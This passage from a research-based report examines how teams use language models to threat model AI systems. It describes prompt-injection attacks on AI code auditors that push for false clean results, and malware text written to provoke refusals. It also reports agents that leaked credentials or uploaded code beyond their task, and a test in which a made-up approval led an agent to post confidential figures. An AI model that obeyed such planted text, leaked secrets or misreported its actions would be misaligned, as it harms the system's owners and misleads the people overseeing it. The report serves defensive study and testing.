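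Removing the hidden comments before the models read the text stopped all eight attacks that had succeeded. A filter like this takes little effort and is worth having, but an analyzing tool has to read the code, so it can't discard everything a stranger might have written. The replay also ran each attack only once on each model, and the attackers had not tuned their text to these models.

### False clean results

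An attacker may not need to steal anything from the tool if they can make it report that nothing is wrong. Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) describes a real attempt. In March 2026, the company's researchers found scripts on its platform that ran a proxy service, a use that Cloudflare's automated audits look for. The scripts contained thousands of lines in several languages telling AI reviewers that the code was harmless.

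The researchers then added similar comments to 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive and tested seven models. One of the cheaper models detected 90% of the scripts without the comments, but only 67% with a moderate number of them. Very large numbers of comments worked less well because most models treated the repetition as a sign of fraud.

File size affected detection more than persuasive comments did. Detection fell to between 12% and 18% for very large files, whatever the comments said, partly because the files didn't fit into the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). Cloudflare also reports that detection averaged 53% when the comments made up a tiny share of a file, but such files are likely to be large, so size may explain much of this result too.

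Attackers can also try to stop the analysis. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud ‘Hades’ variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* describes malware from 2026 that opens with text apparently designed to make a language model refuse to examine it. The security company Socket, which found the malware, says conventional scanning rules and checks on the program's behavior still worked.

Models can refuse without any such effort. In Nakibly and Babo's replay, Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items, and none for 6 of them after the hidden text was removed. A refusal blocks the attack, but it leaves the material unexamined. If the publisher turns an empty answer into an empty threat list, the engineers will think the tool found no threats. Ordinary code should mark every refusal and every file that was too long as "not analyzed".

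A team can also run the analysis twice, once with the code comments and once without, and compare the lists of threats. If a threat disappears when the comments are present, an engineer should read the comments. Sometimes they contain a legitimate explanation, such as a note that another service checks the input. This test misses instructions to the model in other places, such as variable names or error messages.

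### Keeping threat models confidential

An attacker who obtains a threat model learns where the system is weak and how to exploit it. A company can replace a leaked password in minutes, but removing an architectural weakness may take months. The threat model is most sensitive while the threats it lists remain unfixed.

Material can leak without an attacker. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reports that a coding assistant exposed live passwords during routine code reviews. According to the Danish version of the story, TechRadar's *Jeg har lækket hemmeligheder*, the assistant needed one access key from a settings file, but it read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks and sent the contents to an outside AI service each time. When the file was missing from another copy of the project, the assistant searched the computer and found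 more passwords.

The tool's own maker can collect the material. Zargarov's *Vibe Coding VS Code Extension Monitors All Developer Activity* examines CodeAudit AI, an add-on that offers AI code reviews. The add-on also uploaded code that developers pasted into their editor, even when they had not asked for a review, and regularly sent the project's structure to its servers. It did all this over an unencrypted connection.

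Saved files and logs can also leak secrets. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of a settings file where Claude Code stores the commands a developer has approved, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*. Apiiro found more in chat transcripts and agents' memory files. The records a company uses to explain a run therefore need the same protection as the material the tool read. Logs should also leave out passwords and keys, because engineers rarely need them to understand a threat.

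Running the model on the company's own machines removes the provider from the diagram, but it can make the analysis worse. The small models that are easiest to run locally did poorly when Pourhanifeh and colleagues had them label threats. A company that prefers a stronger outside model can remove passwords and customers' names before sending anything, and agree on how long the provider keeps the data. It still has to send the architecture, because that is what the model analyzes.

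*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024) advises treating a language model as a potential attacker and giving it nothing that an attacker shouldn't have. A team can't follow this advice completely, because the analyzing tool has to read the design, which an attacker shouldn't have. The team can still withhold keys, customer data and permission to change code, since the model needs none of these to list threats.

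### MATRA and the limits of a sandbox

Which permissions to remove first depends on risk. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for agents that works backward from the harm. The analyst draws a data flow diagram and uses it to list the assets, such as databases and credentials. For each asset, the people responsible for the system rate the business impact of losing its confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. The worst realistic outcomes become impact scenarios, such as "customer records leave the company".

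The analyst then draws an attack tree for each scenario. The scenario is the root, and below it are the objectives an attacker has to achieve, the techniques for achieving them, and the specific routes (called vectors) that this system offers. Each route gets a likelihood based on the skill it requires and the controls already in place. An attacker needs only the easiest route to each objective but has to achieve every objective, so the likelihood of the scenario is

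L = the minimum, over all objectives, of the likelihood of the easiest route to each

Risk is this likelihood multiplied by impact. With low, moderate and high counted as 1, 2 and 3, scores run from 1 to 9.

Van hamme and colleagues applied MATRA to OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can run commands, use files, browse the web and send messages. They imagined a developer who runs a booking website and lets the agent answer customers' emails and query the live database. In one scenario, a malicious customer hides instructions in an attachment to obtain other customers' records, much like the PDF attack on the report service.

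| Scenario | Controls | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Customer obtains other customers' records | None | 9 |
| | Sandbox without network access | 9 |
| | Also a list of permitted email recipients and filtering of links in replies | 3 |
| Agent corrupts booking records by mistake | None | 6 |
| | Read-only access to the database | 3 |
| Competitor overloads the database | None | 9 |
| | Limits on queries | 3 |

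The sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, made no difference to the first scenario. It stopped the agent's commands from reaching the network, but the messaging functions ran outside it, so data could still leave by email or in a link. Closing one route doesn't lower the score while another equally easy one stays open. The later controls closed the remaining routes. The likelihood of successful prompt injection stayed high throughout, because the agent's job is to read customers' emails.

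These scores are expert ratings, not measured attack rates. When impact is high, 3 is the lowest possible score. A fall from 9 to 3 therefore means only that the analysts rated at least one necessary objective as unlikely to succeed, not that two-thirds of the risk is gone. The controls can also remove useful functions. In the scenario with corrupted records, the developer had asked the agent to cancel old unpaid bookings, and an agent with read-only access couldn't cancel even the right ones. Van hamme and colleagues also suggest letting the agent prepare such a change for a person to confirm.

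### Limiting what the analyzing tool can do

Read-only access costs an analyzing tool much less, since it can list threats without changing anything. Four harms matter most for the company's tool:

| Harm | What has to happen besides prompt injection | Most useful control |
|---|---|---|
| A key leaks | The model can reach the key and has a way to send it out | Ordinary code adds the key to each request, out of the model's reach |
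| Unfixed weaknesses become public | The output reaches a public page | The publisher can write only to a private list |
| Malicious code enters the product | The tool can change the repository | A person makes every code change |
| A serious threat is missing from the list | People rely on the list without another check | A separate check of the list |

Suppose the tool can browse the web, comment on public pull requests and change code. Turning off only web access leaves the risk of a leak at 9, because the model can still put the data in a public comment. It is better to place a control at the publisher, since everything the model produces has to pass through it. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) found a similar pattern in a healthcare system, where different kinds of attack ran through a few shared components. A control at one of those components blocks several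 attack paths.

Microsoft (2026) recommends the Rule of Two, which says that an AI workflow should never have more than two of these three capabilities: reading untrusted text, accessing sensitive systems or secrets, and changing things or communicating with the outside. An analyzing tool can easily end up with all three. The company could split it into two jobs. One would examine strangers' proposed changes and could comment publicly, but would have no access to private documents or secrets. The other would read the private design and write only to the private list. Because this second job would still read the code of outside libraries, it should be able to communicate only through the model provider and the publisher.

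Least privilege protects the company's keys and code from the tool, but it doesn't make the tool's answers correct. The tool needs permission to write a threat list, and that permission is enough to produce a false list, such as one that omits a threat.

### Who checks the checker?

The company could ask another language model to threat model the analyzing tool, but that model is also part of an LLM system that needs its own threat model. If each level needs a language model to check it, the checking never ends. Adding levels may also achieve little, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

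Nakibly and Babo's study shows how much can depend on the last level. They used two language models to sort hidden text, and then people reviewed every item that remained after an automatic check for standard templates. The models had labeled 1,019 of these items as attacks, but the reviewers confirmed only 32 of them. The reviewers also found 11 attacks that the models had labeled as something else, which brought the total to 43. Without the human review, the study would have reported more than 20 times the real number of attacks and still missed about a quarter of the real ones. The models were still useful, because people could not have read all 4.9 million items with hidden text.

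The regress can end if each level is simpler than the one below it and the last level doesn't use a language model. For the company, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Report service | Emails and PDFs from strangers | Look up one customer and send a report |
| Analyzing tool | Code, documents and tool descriptions | Write to a private threat list |
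| Review of the analyzing tool | The tool's diagram and permissions | Give an engineer a page of text |
| Permission test | The tool's configuration | Pass or fail |

The permission test is a short program that compares the tool's actual permissions with an approved list and tries a few forbidden actions, such as opening an outside web page. An engineer can read the whole program, and its result doesn't depend on the text in a design document or on what the model understood. If the tool has no token for changing code, it can't use one, even if the analysis goes badly wrong.

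This answer relies on ordinary security software, which can itself have flaws. Microsoft found that Claude Code's GitHub Action ran commands in a sandbox without the workflow's secrets, but its file-reading function ran outside the sandbox and could reach them. A test that tried only commands would have missed this flaw, which Anthropic fixed within a week of the report. The preview flaw that Noma Labs found bypassed three layers of protection, and the researchers also found a way around the first patch.

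Somebody also has to think of the forbidden actions to test. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that an attack tree can be only as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues allow. Under their scoring rule, missing a single route can produce a score of 3 when the true score is 9. Finding that route is also threat modeling, though of a much smaller system. Language models can help, but they may need a person to direct them. Microsoft's researchers first let a frontier model probe the GitHub Action by itself for an hour, and it found nothing useful. They found the flaw after giving a model the source code and directing its work themselves.

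The answer is weakest for the accuracy of the threat list. A short program can verify that the tool has no permission to change code, but not that the list contains every serious threat. The final human reviewer may miss the same gap, especially after a long run of good results. More levels of review don't solve this unless at least one brings in new evidence about the report service, such as whether its lookup actually refuses to return another customer's record.

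## Checking the analysis against code and tests

Suppose an analyzing model proposes that the report service's lookup can return another customer's record. An engineer can settle the question in minutes by calling the lookup on behalf of customer A and asking for customer B. If B's record comes back, the threat is real, whatever any model concluded. This is grounding: tying a claim about a system to evidence outside the language model, such as code, configuration or a test result. The evidence can lead a team to keep a threat, drop it or change its rank:

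| Proposed threat | Evidence from outside the model | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden line in a PDF makes the model fetch another customer's record | The lookup returns B's record when the request is for A | Keep and fix first |
| An attacker reads other customers' documents in the vector database | The running service connects to two data stores, and neither is a vector database | Drop |
| A 3,000-page PDF ties up the report writer | A test file delays other reports by four minutes | Keep, but rank below the first |

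The team needs more evidence to drop a threat than to keep one. A single successful test proves that a threat is real, but a team that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place. The team can drop threats involving the vector database because it can list every store the service connects to and confirm that the database isn't one of them.

A model can also attach evidence to its claims, such as a file name and line number, but somebody still has to check that the line supports the claim. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers on security agents, points out that completing a task doesn't show that an agent used its evidence faithfully.

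### Descriptions that don't match the code

An agent chooses a tool by reading its description, because it normally can't see the code. Many tools connect to agents through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools, each with a name, a description and a list of inputs. The protocol doesn't check the description against the code. Researchers call a mismatch between them "description-code inconsistency", and *ACaM* cites studies that found it in 10% to 13% of cases.

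In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. They found that 9.9% of the tools had descriptions that didn't match their code, and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. Most of these tools are unreliable rather than dangerous. The largest group, 35% of the inconsistent tools, had descriptions of something the code doesn't do. About a quarter of the inconsistent tools, roughly 470, had undeclared side effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere. That is just under 3% of the tools the researchers could check.

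A model that analyzes only the descriptions will repeat these errors. Suppose the report service's lookup is described as "Returns the record of the customer who wrote in", but the code accepts any customer number. From that description, the model will conclude that the lookup is restricted and leave the PDF attack off its list. The result is the same as with invented context, except that a person wrote the false statement.

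Giving the model the code helps, but the results still depend on how the question is worded. Shi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare descriptions with code for 400 tools that they had checked by hand. The model found only 47% of the mismatches when asked whether each pair was consistent. It found all of them when asked whether each pair was inconsistent, but 21% of the pairs it flagged were actually consistent. Their tool uses both prompts and a third to settle disagreements, and it reached 97% recall and 96% precision.

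The 97% recall is probably an overestimate for ordinary use, because the checker had already flagged half the tools in the sample. Among the 200 unflagged tools, reviewers found 5 mismatches. If that rate holds for all of the roughly 15,000 unflagged tools, the checker missed about 380 and its recall was closer to 83%. Asking both ways is still useful in threat modeling. A team can ask the model whether a safeguard works and, in a separate session, how it could fail, then check the code wherever the answers conflict.

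### ACaM: following a secret through two tools

ACaM, from researchers at Pennsylvania State University and IBM, analyzes an agent's source code to work out what the agent can do, before anyone deploys it. The researchers illustrate this with a small agent with two tools. The first, `get_news`, reads an access token for a news service, saves it in a dictionary that all the tools share, and uses it to fetch headlines. The second, `sync_prefs`, sends everything in that dictionary to a server that stores the user's preferences. Neither tool looks harmful by itself, but together they send the token to a server that doesn't need it.

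ACaM first builds a flow graph, much like a data flow diagram, from the code. The graph has a node for each tool, the agent's control loop, the language model and each channel that carries data. The channels here are the environment variable that holds the token, the shared dictionary and the two web requests. The graph shows that `get_news` writes to the dictionary and `sync_prefs` reads from it. A language model reviews the rules for recognizing channels and suggests missing ones. If it invents a channel, no line of code matches, so nothing is added to the graph.

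Each channel then receives a secrecy label of public, internal or secret. The environment variable starts as secret because its name identifies a credential. The web requests start as public and the dictionary as internal. A language model can raise these starting labels but can't lower them. Static analysis then follows the data, processing each writer before its readers. `get_news` puts the token in the dictionary, so the dictionary's label rises to secret and `sync_prefs` now reads a secret.

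The analysis tracks untrusted text separately from secret data. Headlines from the web are public, so if the analysis used a single secrecy scale, a mixture of headlines and a secret would be marked only as secret, with no record that part of it came from outside. In the report service, one track would follow customer records toward the outgoing mail, and the other would follow the PDF toward the model.

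Next, ACaM fills in a form for each component, with 19 standard properties and some specific to the agent. Static analysis answers whatever follows directly from the code, such as whether `get_news` reads a secret, and locks those answers. The language model gets only the remaining questions, for one component at a time, such as whether the component leaks a secret. `get_news` doesn't leak the token, because it sends it only to the news service that needs it. `sync_prefs` leaks a secret only if another tool has put one in the dictionary. The form accepts conditional answers like this one, so the model doesn't have to guess what the other tool does.

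Ordinary code then resolves the conditions. Because `get_news` puts a secret in the dictionary, the answer for `sync_prefs` becomes yes. A graph search, also without a language model, finds the whole path from the environment variable through `get_news`, the dictionary and `sync_prefs` to the preferences server.

The model's output can't override a fact established by static analysis. If the model labeled `get_news` as reading no secrets, the software would restore the correct answer from the code. Anything the analysis can't resolve stays "unknown" instead of counting as safe. But this rule can't correct answers that only the model supplies. If the model classified the preferences server as having a good reason to receive the token, ACaM could still miss the leak.

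### How much the static analysis adds

The researchers collected 43 real agents from public repositories. To test ACaM against known answers, they took 10 of these agents and made 14 altered copies with hidden leaks. They filled in the standard properties by hand for all 24 versions. For each hidden leak, they scored seven facts, including which secret leaks, which tool starts the leak, the path the secret takes and where it leaves.

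| Test | ACaM | Best language model alone | Static analysis alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard properties, 24 agents (macro-F1) | 98.3% | 81.4% | 93.4% |
| Reconstructing leaks, 14 agents (0 to 1) | 0.980 | 0.903 | 0.342 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, so rare answers count as much as common ones. The two figures for static analysis come from different tools. The 93.4% is for ACaM without its language model, and the 0.342 is for Pysa, an existing analyzer that can't represent a model that chooses tools. The researchers didn't test ACaM without its language model on the leaks, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.980 depends on that model.

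On the leaks, the best language model alone came within 0.077 of ACaM, or about half a fact out of seven. It also read the source code, so this comparison doesn't measure the benefit of code over descriptions. It suggests that a capable model with access to the code can find most of what ACaM finds, and a team can try that without building anything. In practice the gap may be larger, because the task told the models what kind of chain to look for, and the researchers used the best of three prompting methods for each agent. A team couldn't know in advance which method would be best. But newer models may do better than the ones tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

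Most of ACaM's advantage came from tracing the middle of the path. The language models usually identified the secret and the exit, but they failed to give the full sequence of steps in 40% of all runs, compared with 7% for ACaM. The missing steps can matter for the repair. A developer who sees that the token passes through the shared dictionary can keep it out, which also protects it from any tool added later. The models also tended to stop at the first route they found. In one real agent, ACaM found five routes to the same unrestricted Python interpreter, so closing the first would have left four open.

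The researchers then ran ACaM on all 43 agents without planting anything. They confirmed by hand that 123 critical paths exist in the code, and they built working exploits for ten critical and high-severity findings. Six of the exploits run an attacker's code. Two of them do so when the agent starts, before the language model makes any decision, so a safer model wouldn't prevent them.

The evidence for the other findings, about 1,800 paths, is weaker. Another language model agent judged whether each was real, and it accepted 99.4% of the high-severity candidates and 98.4% of the medium ones. The candidates may have been that good, or the judge may have been too lenient. The judge ran on the same model that ACaM uses by default, so the two could make the same mistakes. Of these paths, 1,692 show untrusted text reaching a language model, about 39 per agent. Reading outside text is often the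 agent's job, so a team would still have to decide which of these paths matter.

ACaM handles only Python and needs the source code, so it can't analyze a tool that runs on another company's server. Code written to evade analysis is also out of scope. The researchers planted the test leaks themselves, modeling them on published attacks, and real leaks may take forms they didn't think of.

### Well-formed but wrong

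ThreatForest, the staged system from AWS described earlier, uses ordinary code more narrowly. Language model agents write the threats, the attack trees and the fixes, and a short program checks the form of the output at each stage. For example, it checks that each threat refers to components found in the repository, that each step in a tree has a valid parent and that each fix refers to a technique in the tree. If the output fails, the agent that produced it can retry a limited number of times. These checks take little compute and give the same result every time, but Leo and colleagues acknowledge that the checks can't catch output that is well formed but wrong.

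The system's software matched 1,683 attack steps to techniques in the official ATT&CK list by comparing vectors of their descriptions. Every match would therefore pass a check that the technique exists, but a panel of language models judged only 29% of the matches defensible. When a language model named the techniques instead, the panel accepted 63%. The panel ran on the same model family as that model, so shared errors may have raised the second figure.

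A threat can also pass the check on components by listing a real component in the field that the program checks, even if its text mentions an imaginary one. This may explain why references to technology missing from the scan remained so common.

### Running the attack

Static analysis can show that a path exists in the code, but a safeguard may block it when the agent runs. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by running attacks on the agent. The tool builds a graph from the agent's code and marks known weaknesses, suspected weaknesses and the agent's own safeguards on it. It then searches for paths by which an attacker's text could reach dangerous operations, such as running commands. For each path, a language model writes a test attack and works it into a realistic conversation. AgentLens runs the conversation in a controlled environment and checks what the agent did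 against conditions the researchers set in advance. Experts then review the results.

AgentLens produced 70 paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities in five open-source coding agents, taking about 40 minutes per agent. Twelve of the vulnerabilities now have entries in CVE, the public register of software vulnerabilities. In a separate test on OpenClaw, AgentLens found 15 of 20 known vulnerabilities with no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6, the model AgentLens uses, found at most two in any of three runs on its own. The unconfirmed paths in the five coding agents may still be exploitable, since a better attack might have worked.

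A successful attack also doesn't show whether the behavior was forbidden. In one confirmed case, the coding agent Aider fetched an internal cloud address that it should arguably never contact. But the test conversation included a request to fetch that address, and Aider asks the user to confirm such requests. This is a serious flaw if strangers can give the agent instructions on a shared server, but if the only user is a developer on a private laptop, the agent did what its owner asked.

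Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, treat the permitted boundary as something to infer and test. They looked for MCP tools that an attacker could steer into revealing files outside the tool's proper area. The code shows which files a tool can reach, but not which ones it is supposed to reach. Their system therefore drafts a boundary from the tool's launch settings, inputs, description and code, with help from a language model. It places a fake credential outside the boundary and runs three tests:

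1. Without a sandbox, the attack must return the fake credential.
2. Inside a sandbox that enforces the boundary, a normal request must still work.
3. Inside the same sandbox, the attack must fail.

The second test catches a boundary so strict that the tool can't do its job. The researchers confirmed 150 vulnerable cases this way, but the boundary is still inferred, and the tool's owner might dispute it.

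The company behind the report service could use the same design. It could put an invented order number in customer B's record, use customer A's account to send a PDF with a hidden line, and search the outgoing mail for that number. After restricting the lookup, it would check that an ordinary question from A still produces a useful report, then repeat the attack.

Commercial code-security agents also verify their findings, but in different ways. OpenAI describes Codex Security as testing suspected vulnerabilities in an isolated environment where possible. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review filters out likely false positives with fixed rules and a second pass by a language model. Unlike a second pass by a model, which may repeat the first one's errors, a reproduced attack is evidence from outside the model. Before relying on a finding marked as verified, a team should find out which kind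 of check it passed.

### What live testing adds

The code in a repository may differ from what a company runs. Someone may have deployed an older version, changed a setting or given the service a more powerful key. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tests MCP servers reachable over the internet and notes that an earlier scan of 39,884 repositories tested no deployed servers. A live test, preferably on a copy of the service with the same settings and invented data, covers these differences.

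Testing also shows how the language model behaves. In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prepared 46 attack scenarios for ten real agent applications. In one scenario, an ordinary member of a group chat wanted figures from a confidential memo that only a second, private agent could read. The group's agent refused the first request. In the fourth message, the attacker claimed that a project lead had given approval and included a made-up quote. The agent accepted this without checking, and after one more message it obtained the figures from the private agent and posted them in the chat. Static analysis could have shown that the two agents could exchange messages, but not that a false claim of approval would be enough to obtain the figures.

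Zhou and colleagues judge success by examining messages, files and application records. They don't rely on the agent's reply, because an agent can report an action it never took, or take one without mentioning it. The attack tool's own verdict isn't enough either. The test for the report service should therefore check the mail that was sent rather than the model's account of what it wrote.

Failed attacks are harder to interpret. In another scenario, a coding agent refused to reveal a credential over ten messages. Zhou and colleagues conclude only that the attack tool did not demonstrate a leak under those conditions, since a different approach might have succeeded. Even for a single fixed attack, a team must see it fail in 149 independent trials in a row to be 95% confident that it works less than 2% of the time. Testing the lookup is much easier. If ordinary code rejects every request for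 another customer's record, the team doesn't need to know how often a hidden line causes the model to request one.

### Threats that no code check can settle

Some harmful actions look like normal use. An account manager at the report company may open a customer's record to correct an address or to sell the order history to a competitor, and the query is the same and permitted in both cases. A code review can establish which records the manager can open, and a test can confirm that the limits work, but neither can show what the manager intends to do with the data. There is no bug to fix here, but the company can narrow each manager's access and watch for unusual activity.

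Ordinary code can catch only some of the errors in a well-formed answer. Suppose a report advises a customer to expand because demand is rising, but a single large order appears to have distorted the trend in the records. The report goes to the right person, reveals nothing confidential and passes every permission check. Code can catch an invented number by comparing each figure with the records, but it can't determine whether accurate figures support the advice. Someone who understands the market has to judge that on a sample of reports, which would give an estimated error rate but wouldn't prove that the next report is sound.

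A team that dropped every threat it couldn't tie to a line of code or a successful attack would lose both the account manager threat and the advice threat. The threat list needs a separate status for them, such as "not testable in code", and a note of what other evidence would change their rank. That evidence could be access logs or past incidents for the account managers, and the rate of serious errors in the sampled reports for the advice.

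## What human reviewers catch, and when the help is worth its cost

Someone has to read the list of threats before anyone acts on it, and only a person can judge the threats that no test can settle. When Shostack taught his first course on threat modeling with AI, at an OWASP event, some participants got more than 50 pages out of a chatbot, and Shostack + Friends report that no one wanted to review them. Some participants reduced the volume by asking for short bullet lists or giving an example of the output they wanted. When participants did read the output critically, one reaction was "Before this course, I would have accepted this as a good threat model!"

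Participants also enjoyed the work, which may be partly why no one wanted to "stop producing and start evaluating", according to *LLM Threat Modeling Is Fun* on the Shostack + Friends Blog. A chatbot encourages its user and keeps suggesting next steps, so producing more feels like progress. Some people spend longer tuning a prompt than the task would have taken without the chatbot.

*Adventures in LLM Coding*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, describes how Shostack had Claude 3 write a program that builds Spotify playlists for a music festival, then asked it to threat model the code. It drew a data flow diagram, and he thought they were doing pretty well. Later he moved the program to another folder, which broke its login, and while fixing that he found a file containing an access token. The diagram didn't include the file, and he couldn't get the model to find it even with specific prompts.

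These are a trainer's observations. The posts don't include a count of participants who accepted bad output or a comparison with people who worked without AI, and Shostack sells courses that teach people to do better.

### Experiments with people

Over-reliance means accepting a model's output with less checking than its error rate warrants. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research on automated aids that distinguishes two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by keeping a threat to a database that doesn't exist, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it, as Shostack missed the token file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both errors in aviation and monitoring tasks and finds similar over-reliance when people make decisions with AI, including medical diagnoses.

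*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) reports the most direct test of how people judge threats, a pilot in which 41 master's students assessed ten threats to each of two systems, one for updating a GitHub repository and one for deploying software on Kubernetes. Half of the threats were bogus. Some students could ask ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) about each threat, and some had a data flow diagram.

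| Help available | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) | Correct judgments (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| ChatGPT | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| ChatGPT and diagram | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students with ChatGPT accepted more threats, both real and bogus. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that they were hardly better at telling them apart. Students who had both ChatGPT and the diagram did little better than guessing, which would give 10 correct judgments. All 21 students with ChatGPT took the first advice it gave, and only two of them had hands-on security experience. Yet 10 of the 21 agreed that it was useful for the GitHub threats and 14 for the Kubernetes threats.

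Each group had only about ten students, so these differences could partly be chance. A current model would also give better advice than GPT-3.5. Some of the "bogus" threats are debatable. In one, an attacker without privileges submits code to the repository. The researchers reject it because GitHub's branch protection rules prevent this, but those rules apply only if the repository's owner sets them. A careful analyst would keep the threat until someone confirmed that the rules were in place.

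Fixing vulnerabilities is a related task because people again have to decide whether to trust a model's answer. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) had eight PhD students each repair four vulnerable programs, two with GPT-4o mini and two without. Hidden security tests checked whether each repair removed the weakness or only passed the tests the students could run.

| Measure | With the model | Without it |
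|---|---|---|
| Average time | 13.8 minutes | 15.6 minutes |
| Passed the functional tests | 8 of 16 (50%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Passed the security tests | 8 of 16 (50%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Passed the functional tests but not the security tests | 0 | 2 |
| Ran out of time | 7 | 5 |

Attempts with and without the model differed by only one repair on the security tests. The time saved is uncertain because the researchers stopped each task at 20 minutes. More attempts with the model reached that limit, so the limit probably lowered their average time more than it lowered the average for attempts without the model. Biolo and colleagues calculate that they need 60 participants to detect a medium-sized effect, and they plan a full study. The students said they relied on the model and trusted its output with little checking because they didn't know much about the vulnerabilities.

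Larger studies of coding have had mixed results. According to Biolo and colleagues' summary, Perry and colleagues found in a study of 47 people that those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated it as more secure, while Sandoval and colleagues found only marginal differences among 58 people. The clearest evidence of over-reliance comes from Serafini and colleagues, who gave 76 participants a version of ChatGPT set up to recommend MD5, an insecure way of protecting data. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompt overcame the participants' trust in it. Telling reviewers that a model can be wrong is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent over-reliance.

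None of these studies measures what happens when experienced analysts review a generated threat model. They show that inexperienced people can follow bad advice, but not how often experienced analysts do, or how many missing threats either group would notice.

### What makes a threat worth reading

A traditional tool might report "User can be spoofed". Verreydt and colleagues contrast this with a generated threat in which an attacker holds up a photograph or video to fool a facial recognition system. The generated threat helps because it describes something a developer can check.

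Other generated entries contained less information than their length suggested. ChatGPT warned that attackers could repeatedly try different feature vectors (the numbers that represent a face) and recommended limiting attempts, which is standard advice for any login. STRIDE GPT listed a safeguard, "log all successful and failed authentication attempts", as a threat. For the theft of stored feature vectors, ChatGPT suggested a fix, while STRIDE GPT explained why the theft would matter, and a developer needs both. Verreydt and colleagues have not yet tested which descriptions users find useful.

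User opinions measure only part of a tool's usefulness. In *Auspex* (2025), an evaluation of a threat modeling copilot, experts mostly agreed that the copilot improved the experience. But many of Mbaka and Tuma's students liked a tool and judged threats no better with it.

### The cost of reading

On average, a reviewer has to read 1/precision entries to find one real threat. Using the Carnegie Mellon project's figures, that is about two entries at a precision of 0.46 and about seven at 0.14. If each entry takes five minutes to check, finding a real threat takes about 11 minutes at the higher precision and 36 at the lower. Results in practice can be closer to the lower figure. Biolo and colleagues cite a study by Steenhoek and colleagues in which 17 professional developers found only 18% of an AI tool's vulnerability alerts useful without significant problems, or one in every five to six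 alerts.

What the team already knows matters too, because a threat that is already on its list adds little. The reading time per new real threat is

T = t / (p × n)

where t is the time to check one entry, p is precision and n is the share of the real threats that are new to the team. Halving the checking time helps as much as doubling the precision, so a description that identifies the component and the flaw is worth having even if the list contains just as many wrong entries.

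In the earlier example, the tool generated 40 threats to the report service, of which 18 were real. Reading all 40 takes 200 minutes at five minutes each. The experts had listed 20 threats, including 12 of the 18 real ones, so only six are new to them. For an untrained team that would have found five of the 18 by itself, 13 would be new.

| Without the tool, the company would have | New real threats | Entries read per new threat | Minutes per new threat |
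|---|---|---|---|
| The expert list | 6 | 6.7 | 33 |
| An untrained team's list | 13 | 3.1 | 15 |
| No threat model | 18 | 2.2 | 11 |

The figures in the table are for a reader who judges every entry correctly. Readers who made mistakes at the same rates as Mbaka and Tuma's students did without help would keep 13 of the 18 real threats and 7 of the 22 wrong ones. A wrong threat that gets through the review takes up far more than five minutes, because an engineer may spend days building a safeguard the product doesn't need.

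The hours saved are harder to estimate. The Carnegie Mellon researcher didn't measure them, and the patching pilot saved less than two minutes per task. Even a large gain in coverage can be hard to weigh against the time spent on review. On VulnBank, ThreMoLIA's combined output covered 23 more vulnerabilities than Microsoft's tool, but Adamov and colleagues leave precision to a later paper. Without it, a team can't calculate how much output it would have to read to find those 23.

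### Compared with an expert workshop

Suppose the experts' list came from a workshop in which five people met for two three-hour sessions. That is 30 hours of staff time, or 90 minutes per threat. Reading the generated list afterwards takes 33 minutes for each of the six new threats, which is a good use of time. If the precision were 0.14 and the share of new threats stayed the same, reading would take 107 minutes per new threat, and the team might do better to hold another session.

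Replacing the workshop with the tool would save the company almost 27 hours and find the six new threats, but it would miss the eight that only the experts found. If one of those eight is the PDF attack, the time saved isn't worth missing it.

A workshop also has benefits that don't appear in a threat list. In *How could LLMs change threat modeling*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack argues that much of a workshop's value comes from people taking part. Participants may identify a trust boundary or abandon a bad design and see little reason to write it down. Comparing threat lists therefore leaves out any threat the team eliminated by changing the design during the discussion.

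*AI-Assisted Threat Modeling*, guidance from the energy company Equinor, advises teams not to generate threat models with AI at all. It recommends that they hold their own session first, then use the model to challenge the result, discuss attacks and explain unfamiliar concepts. An account from Okta shows how a model can help someone who already knows the system. Claude listed many threats, most of them irrelevant, but some were to a component that the analyst's team had already hardened. The analyst had skipped those threats because of the hardening, although a good rule is to consider what would happen without it.

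Izar Tarandach, who advocates making threat modeling part of everyday development, uses a language model in conversation. Shostack quotes him as saying the model should be like "that friend who always asks awkward questions at the worst time". Tarandach warns against letting it file threats automatically and against mistaking confident output for accurate output.

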